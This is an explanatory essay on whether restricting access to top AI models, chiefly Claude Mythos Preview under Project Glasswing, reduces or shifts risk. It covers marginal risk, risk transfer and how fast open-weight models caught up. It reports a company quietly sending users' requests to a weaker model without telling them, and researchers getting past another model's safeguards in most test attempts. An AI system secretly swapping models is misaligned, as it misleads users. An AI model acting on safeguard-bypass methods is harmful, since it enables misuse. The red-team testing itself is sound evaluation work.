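# Does restricting access to the most capable AI models reduce societal risk or shift it?

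## What it means to restrict access to an AI model

On 7 April 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced a new large language model, Claude Mythos Preview, but said it would not release it to the public. A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text, including computer code. This one was unusually good at finding flaws in existing software and working out how to exploit them. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws within a few weeks, including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Findings that help software makers fix their products can also help criminals break into them. Anthropic gave the model to about fifty organisations that build or maintain important software, and allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity work.

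This was an access restriction, a rule that keeps some people from using a model, or some of its functions, while allowing others to. Such a rule needs a gatekeeper to decide who gets access, and here that was the developer, Anthropic. The company's *System Card* (2026), the technical document released with the model, attributes the decision largely to the model's hacking skills. A footnote adds that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for handling dangerous models, did not require the restriction.

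The definition of restricted access does not depend on motive. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* suggested that Anthropic may have had two commercial reasons as well as the safety one. The model was costly to run, at five times the price of its predecessor, while Anthropic was short of computing power, and competitors learn something from every public release. Outsiders cannot tell how much either reason mattered. The motive makes no difference to the people shut out, though it may affect how long whoever controls access keeps the restriction after the danger has passed.

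How a developer can restrict access to a model depends on who holds its weights (or parameters), the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model, copy it or change it. Some developers publish the file, which makes the model an open-weight model. Others offer hosted access, keeping the file on their own servers and letting users send in requests over the internet. A host can watch what users do, refuse requests and close accounts. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these controls and can't later change who may use the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of an open-weight model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, for less than $200 of computing.

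### From GPT-2 to structured access

The last major language model that a developer had held back for fear of its effect on society was GPT-2, in 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) described a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained only to predict the next word of a text. It said the public would get a version less than a tenth of that size, because the full model might help people mass-produce fake news, impersonation and spam. In May the company called its method staged release. It would publish increasingly large versions, with time between them to study each, while chosen partners worked with the bigger ones early. The full model came out in November, when OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". That finding is limited evidence about the full model, since the public had used only the smaller versions during those nine months. The delay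 also could not have kept the technique from others for long, as OpenAI conceded at the outset that other researchers could rebuild the model. For that reason the engineer Chip Huyen, quoted in The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, thought staging had achieved little in this case, except perhaps as a precedent.

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, argued that GPT-2 had been restricted in the wrong way. Holding back pieces of information is a poor way to control software, because a user has either too little to run the program or enough to do anything with it. Researchers at Microsoft had published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, and users could find substitutes online. Under structured access, the developer lets people use a model but keeps the file, with one set of controls on who may use it and for what, and another to stop users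 from altering or copying it. Shevlane's example was GPT-3, which OpenAI ran on its own servers for approved users. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, then set out six levels of access: fully closed, staged, hosted, programmable (where other software can call the model), downloadable and fully open. More open access lets more people audit a model but leaves fewer able to control it, while more closed access concentrates power over it in a few hands. For several years after GPT-2, developers mostly tested their models, added safeguards (technical measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests) and then let anyone use them, or, as Meta did with LLaMA, shared the weights. Withholding returned in 2026, this time with the hosting and vetting that Shevlane had described.

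### Six kinds of restriction

The tightest restriction is internal use, where nobody outside the company has access to the model. Anthropic first opened an early version of Mythos Preview to its own staff on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour review meant to ensure that the model would not damage the company's systems. Partners joined some weeks before the public announcement. A developer does not have to tell anyone that it is using a model internally.

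Under vetted access, the gatekeeper checks each organisation or person and approves some of them. According to Jaano Junction's *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, OpenAI did this in April 2026 with GPT-Rosalind, a life sciences model that outperformed its public models in chemistry and biology and was at first reserved for "qualified customers".

Staged release differs in that the developer plans to widen access over time. The stages can be model sizes, as they were for GPT-2, or groups of customers. According to press reports cited in *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees in 2026 that GPT-5.6 would be released as a limited preview to a small group of businesses, at the US government's request.

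A gatekeeper can also restrict access by nationality or region, which may admit one hospital and exclude another that is equally careful. The US government temporarily suspended all access to Claude Mythos 5, one of Mythos Preview's successors, through an export control directive. After the controls ended, Anthropic restored the model for a set of US organisations, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page.

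By far the most common way to restrict a model is to keep its weights private and sell use of it to anyone who pays, though few people think of this as a restriction. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, was sold this way, at $3 for every million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sent in. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) compares it with Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. To run the Llama model on their own machines at full precision and with its longest inputs, users needed twelve specialised processors at about $25,000 each, or about $300,000 before the cost of servers. A small laboratory that could not afford this, and had no company to host the model for it, would have found the closed model easier to use than the open one. The paper therefore distinguishes release, meaning what a developer makes available, from access, meaning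 whether a given person can use it in practice.

Finally, a developer can give everyone access to a model but block particular functions. Anthropic sold Claude Fable 5 widely but blocked cybersecurity work that could help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a similar restriction, in which business customers can have Mythos 5 scan their own code and return a list of flaws with suggested repairs, but cannot query the model directly.

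Developers combine these. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic kept the weights, vetted the users and limited by contract what they might do.

### A withheld model still exists

These measures differ from a pause in development, in which a developer stops training more capable systems. Anthropic did not pause. The system card describes learning from Mythos Preview while the company builds its next generation of models for general use, and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 have followed. Meanwhile, the withheld model remained on servers, Anthropic's staff used it, and an intruder could have reached it through any partner's account. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* reported that at least one group had already gained unauthorized access through one of Anthropic's vendors.

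Rivals also kept building models, and outsiders kept the models they already had, so they lacked only the added capability of Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of the firms with early access, reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on a test of cyber skills, compared with 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8, then the strongest model Anthropic offered to the public. The gap is large, but outsiders still had models with considerable cyber skills, although the public versions of those two models also limited high-risk security work.

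### The design of Project Glasswing

Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview, Project Glasswing, had eleven outside launch partners: Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the chipmakers NVIDIA and Broadcom, the network and security firms Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model to scan their own code and open-source code, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain.

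Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Understanding AI reports that the thousand model runs that found the OpenBSD flaw cost $20,000 in computing, so the credits would cover about five thousand searches of that size if Anthropic charged for them at the same rate. Anthropic also donated $4 million, of which $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and on the flaws that partners had fixed, as far as it could disclose them.

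The stated purpose was to give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected that other developers would soon have equally capable models, and that some of these would reach people with no interest in using them safely. Until then, defenders could look for flaws with the same skill that attackers would later have, and repair them. For this to work, partners have to turn findings into repairs, and the repairs have to reach the machines that run the software, before a comparable model becomes available elsewhere. The purpose also explains the choice of partners. If a handful of companies make the software everyone depends on, a repair at one of them protects many people who will never use Mythos Preview. The benefit is much less certain for software outside that shared base, such as a system commissioned by one hospital, which attackers can also target.

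On 2 June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries. They added industries largely missing from the first group, including power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. Each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access to the model. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 and reported that Anthropic declined to name the added organisations.

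Anthropic did not present this size as final. In the same announcement, it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber capabilities. It added that it did not yet have safeguards strong enough for a general release at that level, and that it knew of no other developer that did. In October it made the project part of a wider scheme with three tiers of vetted access, which security teams can apply for.

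### Four worries

The debate over such restrictions concerns dangerous capabilities, concentrated power, weak oversight and unequal access. Restrictions are meant to address the first concern, that a model in the wrong hands would let more people do serious harm or let them do it faster. Anthropic forecast in June that many other companies would have models of this class within six to twelve months. If so, a single developer's restriction can postpone the danger, and its value depends on what people do in the meantime.

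Solaiman identified concentrated power as a drawback of the closed end of the gradient. A company that alone holds the best model can use it for its own products and research, and it chooses who else may benefit. According to an article in Just Security, organisations without access may move their systems to the few large firms that have it, which could leave them better protected but more dependent. The article also criticises Glasswing's oversight, arguing that it left too much to the judgement of individual companies. Anthropic did give the model to outside testers, including government bodies, before the announcement, but it chose the testers and wrote the terms.

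*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested that a neutral "staged release board" pick the early users, partly so that auditors would not fear losing access if they published something unflattering. Toh and Jain would have regulators administer access. Anthropic itself wrote in April that an independent body might eventually be the best home for projects like Glasswing. Such a board would address the complaint about who decides, but it would not by itself shorten the wait for access.

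Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), while OpenAI was vetting security researchers for its own less restricted models. Lobbying takes staff and connections, which the schools, hospitals and utilities that Just Security counts among the least protected seldom have to spare. European allies of the United States also largely lacked access that spring, and were asking why a private American company should make decisions that so affected their national security.

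## How to tell a risk reduced from a risk moved

A restriction that eases one of these four worries can worsen another. Keeping Mythos Preview from criminals also kept it from most hospitals, and it left Anthropic and its partners with a tool that few others had. Judging whether a restriction makes society safer on balance requires comparing the total harm with it to the total harm without it. Much of the thinking about how to make this comparison comes from a related decision, whether to publish a model's weights.

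### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined the marginal risk of open-weight models as the extent to which they increase the risk to society from intentional misuse, beyond what closed models or older technologies such as web search already allow. It is a difference between two levels:

marginal risk = risk with the release − risk at the baseline

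A model that accurately describes a dangerous pathogen adds little risk if the same description is already on the internet. If the baseline is instead a more restricted release of the same model, the formula gives the misuse that the restriction prevents. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that this figure is large, since users can get round the safeguards on closed models too. Their definition covers only misuse and leaves out accidents inside the developer and abuse by the gatekeeper, so an analyst measuring the whole effect of a restriction has to add them.

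The method has six steps, which Kapoor and colleagues apply to the automated search for software flaws. The analyst first names the threat, including who would attack and with what resources. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states. The second step is to establish the risk that exists without open models. That risk was already considerable, because an attacker needs only one flaw while a defender has to deal with all of them, and attackers had used automated tools for years. The third step is to consider existing defences, such as layered security and bounties for people who report flaws. The fourth is to look for evidence of added risk. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which malicious users had automated the search for flaws with an open model. The fifth step is to ask how easily society could defend itself against any added risk, and here defenders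 could use the same models to test their own code. The last is to state the uncertainties and assumptions.

They concluded that the marginal risk was low, but the sixth step shows why nobody should apply that finding to 2026. The finding rested on three assumptions: defenders would keep better access to the best tools, they would invest in using them, and improving models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence. Mythos Preview put the third assumption in doubt, and Project Glasswing can be seen as an attempt to keep the first one true.

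The same six steps gave the opposite answer for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, but open models let unskilled users make them, could be tuned to depict a particular person, and in many cases ran on a phone or laptop. Harm to victims had already been documented. A model's marginal risk can therefore be low for one kind of misuse and high for another. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left steps incomplete. Those six may still be right, but on their own they could not show that open models had added to the risk.

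Developers have since used the idea in release decisions. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss model, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, then compared it with existing models (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). Overall, the copy was less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its threshold for high risk. It generally beat other open models in biology, but those models had not had the same dangerous training, so the comparison probably exaggerated its lead. The researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability, and that conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to go ahead.

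That comparison was between test scores, which are only a stand-in for harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticises setting safety thresholds by capability, because how much damage a model does also depends on who wants to attack and what protects the target. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) comes closer to measuring harm. It first estimates the risk without language models, from historical rates and past incidents, and then estimates how much the models add. No such baseline exists for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. The absolute increase in risk also matters more than the percentage increase. As *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

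A single figure for added capability also doesn't show who receives it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) calculates the added capability separately for each group. Suppose a group without access finds an adequate substitute at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance that it still has none after t years is e^(−λt), so immediate release adds q × e^(−λt) to the group's expected capability at that date, where q is the model's usefulness to the group. In Commey's illustrative figures, sophisticated attackers find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders at 0.70. If the model is equally useful to both, release adds 0.39q to the attackers' expected capability after one year and 0.50q to the defenders'. Restriction therefore holds back defenders more than attackers in this example.

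The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. With rates of 0.2 for attackers and 1.5 for defenders, release adds 3.7 times as much to attackers as to defenders. Opportunistic criminals, who have almost no other way to get such a model, gain nearly the full q from release whatever the other groups do. Commey's rates are assumptions, and anyone claiming that a restriction keeps a capability from the people whose access matters would first have to measure the real ones.

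### The creeping baseline

The most common objection to judging models by marginal risk is that small increases can add up over successive releases. Each developer compares its new model with the best already available, finds a small increase in risk and accepts it, and the new model then becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive releases each raised the risk by 5%, the total would rise by 63%, although no single decision looked reckless. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" baseline that includes the riskiest models already available, and reports that developers are inconsistent about which they use.

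A forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a developer can make any increase in risk look acceptable by dividing it into smaller steps, without slowing down. Its author first argued that each developer's share of the total risk must still be substantial, because there are only three to ten leading developers. A commenter replied with an example in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and, if they build it, a 10% chance of making it safe. The first to succeed settles the outcome. The chance of disaster is 89.28%, compared with 86.4% for two developers, so the third adds less than three percentage points. The author conceded the point for risks this large. The example strengthens the objection to using marginal risk, because it shows that a developer's marginal figure can be correct and small even when hardly anyone would accept the total.

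Some developers go further and take a rival's behaviour as the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to this baseline, explicitly or implicitly. OpenAI's April 2025 framework says the company may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a model of high or critical capability without comparable safeguards. Anthropic's May 2025 policy had a similar clause. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies know enough about each other's models to apply such clauses. Even if they did, relaxing safeguards would leave total misuse unchanged only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could switch to it easily and gained nothing from using both. Accidents, such as bad medical advice, rise with the number of people using a poorly protected model, whatever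 attackers do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Google DeepMind a lower score for allowing such comparisons to justify deployment.

The developers reply that a fixed baseline can require sacrifices that protect nobody. If attackers can already use an equally capable model with no safeguards, a second company's strict safeguards prevent little. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body, acknowledges that moving baselines may allow "risk creep", but says fixed ones could handicap developers if others proceed with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's clause applies only if the company says publicly that it has relaxed its safeguards, keeps them stronger than the rival's, and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic promised in such a case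 to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

This reply works for a single decision, but it does not answer the complaint about cumulative risk. A developer needs the marginal figure to know what its own choice changes, but somebody also needs to compare total risk with its level on a fixed date. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026) recommends that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend has changed the proper threshold for release. European transport regulators have a stricter rule that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art, so their baseline also moves, but only towards safety.

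The choice of baseline can decide how long a restriction lasts. If the baseline includes AI models already available, then once a rival releases an equally capable model, releasing the withheld one adds little risk, and the case for withholding it largely disappears. With a pre-AI baseline, the rival's release has given the public a dangerous capability, and releasing the withheld model would add a second source of it.

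### Four ways a risk can move

A restriction can also reduce the misuse of one model but raise some other risk. In the simplest case, it moves the risk to a later date. *'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* reports that Anthropic expected others to match Mythos Preview before long, and that the head of its testing team spoke of "6, 12, 24 months". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. Attacks that criminals could have carried out in April 2026 may therefore come in 2027 instead.

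Risk can move to other actors, who then do the harm or supply the means. The export control directive that halted access to Mythos 5 in June 2026 was aimed at foreign nationals and also covered Fable 5. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, argued in *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) that countries that fear losing American models may switch to Chinese ones. A criminal could do the same, and the American host would then no longer see the requests. This shift is a forecast, and the Stimson Center concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for a model as new as Mythos.

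The same directive shows how risk can shift to other victims. As written, it would have let American staff at a Glasswing partner keep scanning their code with Mythos 5, but not a foreign power company in the programme. If attackers could get a comparable model elsewhere, the foreign company would have become the easier target. In the end everyone lost access, because Anthropic found a rule based on nationality too complex to apply.

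Finally, a restriction can replace one kind of harm with another. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June, it tried to prevent distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities. It sent requests that looked like distillation to a weaker model, at first without telling users. This left people relying on answers from a model they had not chosen. AI researchers objected that the company was misleading its users and hampering open research. Anthropic apologised, and from 11 June it told users when it switched models. A much more serious shift would occur if a company or government abused its exclusive access, because both the kind of harm and the actors causing it would change.

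In health and environmental regulation, *Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995) collected cases in which measures against one danger created others. It calls the danger a measure addresses the target risk, and any danger the measure creates or worsens a countervailing risk. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of the book, sets out its four types of countervailing risk. In a risk offset, the original danger partly returns. For example, fuel-economy rules made driving cheaper, so people drove more. In a substitution, another danger replaces the original, as when the same rules led to smaller cars that protected their occupants less in a crash. A transfer puts the same danger on other people. If a well-organised town blocks an incinerator, the incinerator may go to a town with less political influence. In a transformation, a different danger falls on different people.

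These types distinguish risks by victim and kind of harm, but not by when the harm occurs or who causes it. The last two matter for AI because rivals catch up over time and attackers, unlike chlorine in drinking water, adapt to restrictions.

The older literature also explains why decision-makers overlook such shifts. Regulators tend to ignore a countervailing risk that falls outside their mandate or affects people with no say, a problem Graham and Wiener call the "omitted voice". Similarly, an AI developer can study attempts to misuse its model in its own records, but those records contain nothing about a clinic that never got access.

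A countervailing risk may still be tiny. One chapter of *Risk vs. Risk* finds that the cancer risk from toxic substances in fish is minute compared with the reduction in heart disease from eating more fish. But another concludes that if chlorine in water were reduced, the increase in waterborne disease would probably outweigh the fall in cancer. Whipple, in *Redistributing Risk*, thought that many safety measures, perhaps most, work without conspicuously shifting risk. Esty reports that some environmentalists saw risk analysis as a way to bring in deregulation covertly. Opponents of AI restrictions could use it in the same way, by treating the mere possibility of a shift as a refutation. They need to show how large the shift is, just as supporters need to show how much misuse a restriction prevents.

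### A worked example in invented units

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose that releasing a model openly would cause 10 units of harm over a year through misuse by outsiders, 1 through abuse by the people who hold the model, and 4 through accidents inside the developer. Restricting access cuts the harm from misuse to 4 but raises the harm from abuse to 3, because the holders now have something others lack. Harm from accidents stays at 4 because the developer's staff keep using the model.

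| Invented units of harm over twelve months | Open release | Restriction lasts all year | Rival releases an equal model after three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse by outsiders | 10 | 4 | 8.5 |
| Abuse by the model's holders | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Accidents inside the developer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 11 | 15.5 |

If the restriction lasts all year, it removes six units of misuse, but two of them return as abuse, so the total falls by four. An analyst would overstate the gain by 50% if they counted only misuse, or call the restriction harmful if they counted only abuse.

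In the last column, a rival releases an equal model to everyone after three months. The restriction now works for only a quarter of the year, so it prevents 1.5 units of misuse instead of six, and misuse comes to 8.5. Abuse remains at 3, and the total of 15.5 is slightly worse than under open release. With these figures, a restriction has to keep the capability scarce for four months to match open release, because it takes that long to prevent two units of misuse.

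That result depends on the holders keeping their advantage after the rival's release, perhaps because they have already won customers or gathered information. If the advantage ended with that release, the extra abuse would be half a unit instead of two, and the total would be 14, which is still better than open release. The table also leaves out any lasting protection from the first three months. If defenders used that time to repair flaws, misuse would be lower for the rest of the year.

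### What the sum leaves open

Adding up expected harm does not settle how to compare a likely small harm with an unlikely catastrophe. A certain loss of 10 units and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 have the same expected loss, yet many people would give up more to avoid the second. Commey's model gives extra weight to a wide gap between attackers and defenders, but the user has to supply the value of a catastrophe. The comparison also depends on reversibility. Published model weights cannot be recalled, which is a reason to wait when in doubt. That reason is weaker if restriction also does permanent harm, and Commey allows for some permanent harms, such as political capture of the company that controls access.

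Arithmetic also cannot settle whose losses count. Setting two units of abuse against six of misuse assumes that a unit matters equally whoever suffers it. If the six units fell on insured banks and the two on political dissidents, many people would reject the trade. A national government may not count foreigners' losses at all. The table also omits the benefits of a widely available model, in medicine or teaching for example. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their own method, which has no way to weigh the benefits of releasing a model or the harm of not releasing it.

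The inputs are also uncertain. Commey compared four policies: lasting control, early access for defenders followed by release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. Lasting control came out best in 18.3% of 2,048 combinations of values for thirteen inputs. Changing only the range of each input moved that share from 7.7% with narrower ranges to 32.3% with wider ones, about a fourfold difference. These are shares of the combinations tried, not probabilities that lasting control is the best policy.

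*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes ordinary cost-benefit analysis as poorly suited to such conditions. One alternative it discusses is robust decision making, in which planners test each option against many possible futures instead of choosing the best one for a single forecast. Planners use this method for climate and disaster risks, but its value for frontier AI is largely untested. In the invented example, they would look for a restriction that works tolerably well whether the rival arrives after three months or never. If the restriction and the holders' advantage both ended as soon as the rival released its model, the loss would be 14 units with a rival at three months and 11 with no rival, compared with 15 for open release.

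## How long a restriction keeps a capability scarce

In the invented example, the verdict on a restriction depended on whether a rival released an equal model after three months or never. Events since April 2026 provide real dates for Claude Mythos Preview. The quantity to measure is the lead time, which runs from when a capability first appears to when the people the gatekeeper wanted to exclude can use it.

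A withheld capability can reach people without access by several routes, some faster than others. Rival developers can train an equally capable model. Whoever restricts access cannot prevent this, and the time it takes depends on the rivals' own research. If a rival then publishes its model's weights, anyone can have the capability. Rivals can shorten their work through distillation, which means training on the stronger model's outputs, but only if they can collect many of them. A thief who copies the weights doesn't have to train a model at all, so theft could end the lead in a day. Engineers can also get more out of weaker models by building better software around them, without waiting for a new model.

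### How far ahead Mythos Preview was

The first route was the quickest. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones". Attacking it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

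OpenAI's GPT-5.5 arrived the same month and finished in 2 of 10 attempts, as The Decoder reported. AISI then tested a later version of Mythos Preview, which finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and in the same update gave GPT-5.5's result as 3 of 10. The later Mythos Preview also completed a second network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. These samples are too small to rank models precisely. If two equally good models made ten attempts each and had nine successes between them, a particular one of them would have six or more of the nine by chance almost one time in five.

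The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones. They had no human defenders or defensive software, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. According to Epoch, some people had thought the two models equal because several early comparisons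 used the weaker first version of Mythos Preview, or benchmarks on which both models were already close to the maximum score.

Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development, in which a model receives a known flaw and must build a working attack on it. The index therefore provides little evidence of how well models find flaws. The seven-month figure is also measured against the trend of the best models, most of which are closed, so it suggests when a typical leading developer would have reached the same capability, not when a criminal could use it.

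OpenAI had thus come close within weeks, but with a hosted model whose public version limited high-risk security work. Such a rival ends the first developer's monopoly, but the lead time may last until someone publishes comparable weights.

### From GLM-5.2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In July 2026 AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matches each open-weight model to a closed model with a similar score and counts the months between their release dates. AISI tested the models on its simulated networks and on 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each task. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), performed like Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model,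 performed like Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On "The Last Ones", one of the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of almost seven months.

AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten it had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. It thought the estimate might slightly understate what the open models could do, because it had not tuned its set-up for them. It also warned that the result did not predict whether open models would repeat the jumps Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

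GLM-5.2 had not repeated them. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) had described it as rivalling Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 in agentic ability. But CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged the model's cyber capabilities significantly below those of the strongest closed American models.

The next version came much closer. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai says the model scored 84.5% on the CyberGym benchmark, against 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). This is the earliest result in which an open-weight model matched the Mythos family, but it is weak evidence of equal skill. In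 CyberGym, a model receives a description of an old flaw and has to crash the program. Epoch considers the benchmark essentially saturated, because the best models already score near the maximum and can sometimes crash a program through a different flaw.

Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also tested GLM-5.3. On 29 September they wrote, in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Using simple techniques, they bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that unrestricted rivals are dangerous. But the finding also means that Anthropic's own restriction had lost much of its force, which the company would have less reason to exaggerate. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos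 Preview in Exploit Tests*, summarised the result as a near match. Barry was more cautious in October. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, he placed GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier on Epoch's cyber index. Counting back from the August release, that is early 2026, before Mythos Preview.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was a clearer match. Its weights became public on 4 November. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called it the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level on AISI's tests. Faisal (2026) describes the tests in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*. The first of three new simulated networks had antivirus software on every machine and required a 23-step attack from inside. Kimi finished in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos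 5 in 2. On a harder version, where the attacker starts outside, Kimi finished once and Mythos 5 came within two steps of finishing. Neither broke into the third network, which had no known weakness, in twelve attempts each. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and a successful run cost about $42. AISI did not test exploit development, the skill in which Mythos Preview had stood out most.

AISI compared Kimi with Mythos 5, not Mythos Preview. But Epoch found Mythos 5 modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so a model that matches Mythos 5 on network attacks is probably at least close to Mythos Preview there. Kimi's weights were released 211 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and 253 days after Anthropic's staff first used it. The public lead time was a little under five months if GLM-5.3 counts as close enough to Mythos Preview, and almost seven if only Kimi does. The head of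 Anthropic's testing team spoke of 6, 12 or 24 months, and the lowest figure was about right. Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers, 0.95 substitutes a year, implies an average wait of almost thirteen months, roughly twice the actual lead time.

### Why estimates of the lag differ

In spring 2026, people commonly estimated that open-weight models lagged the most capable models by six to nine months. Later estimates range from two to seven months, depending on what each analyst measured.

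Open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's general index of AI ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of task, measured in human working time, that they can complete with a 50% success rate. The best closed models handled tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open models could at the same point in time. Closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, so open models were about 4.4 months behind.

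*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the date a closed model on public sale first reached the same score on another general index. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open model had been released. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

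| Source | Ability tested | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Faisal on AISI's tests, December 2026 | Network attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4.5 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | Best since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
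| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | Best available | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | Amazon Ergo | About 6 months |

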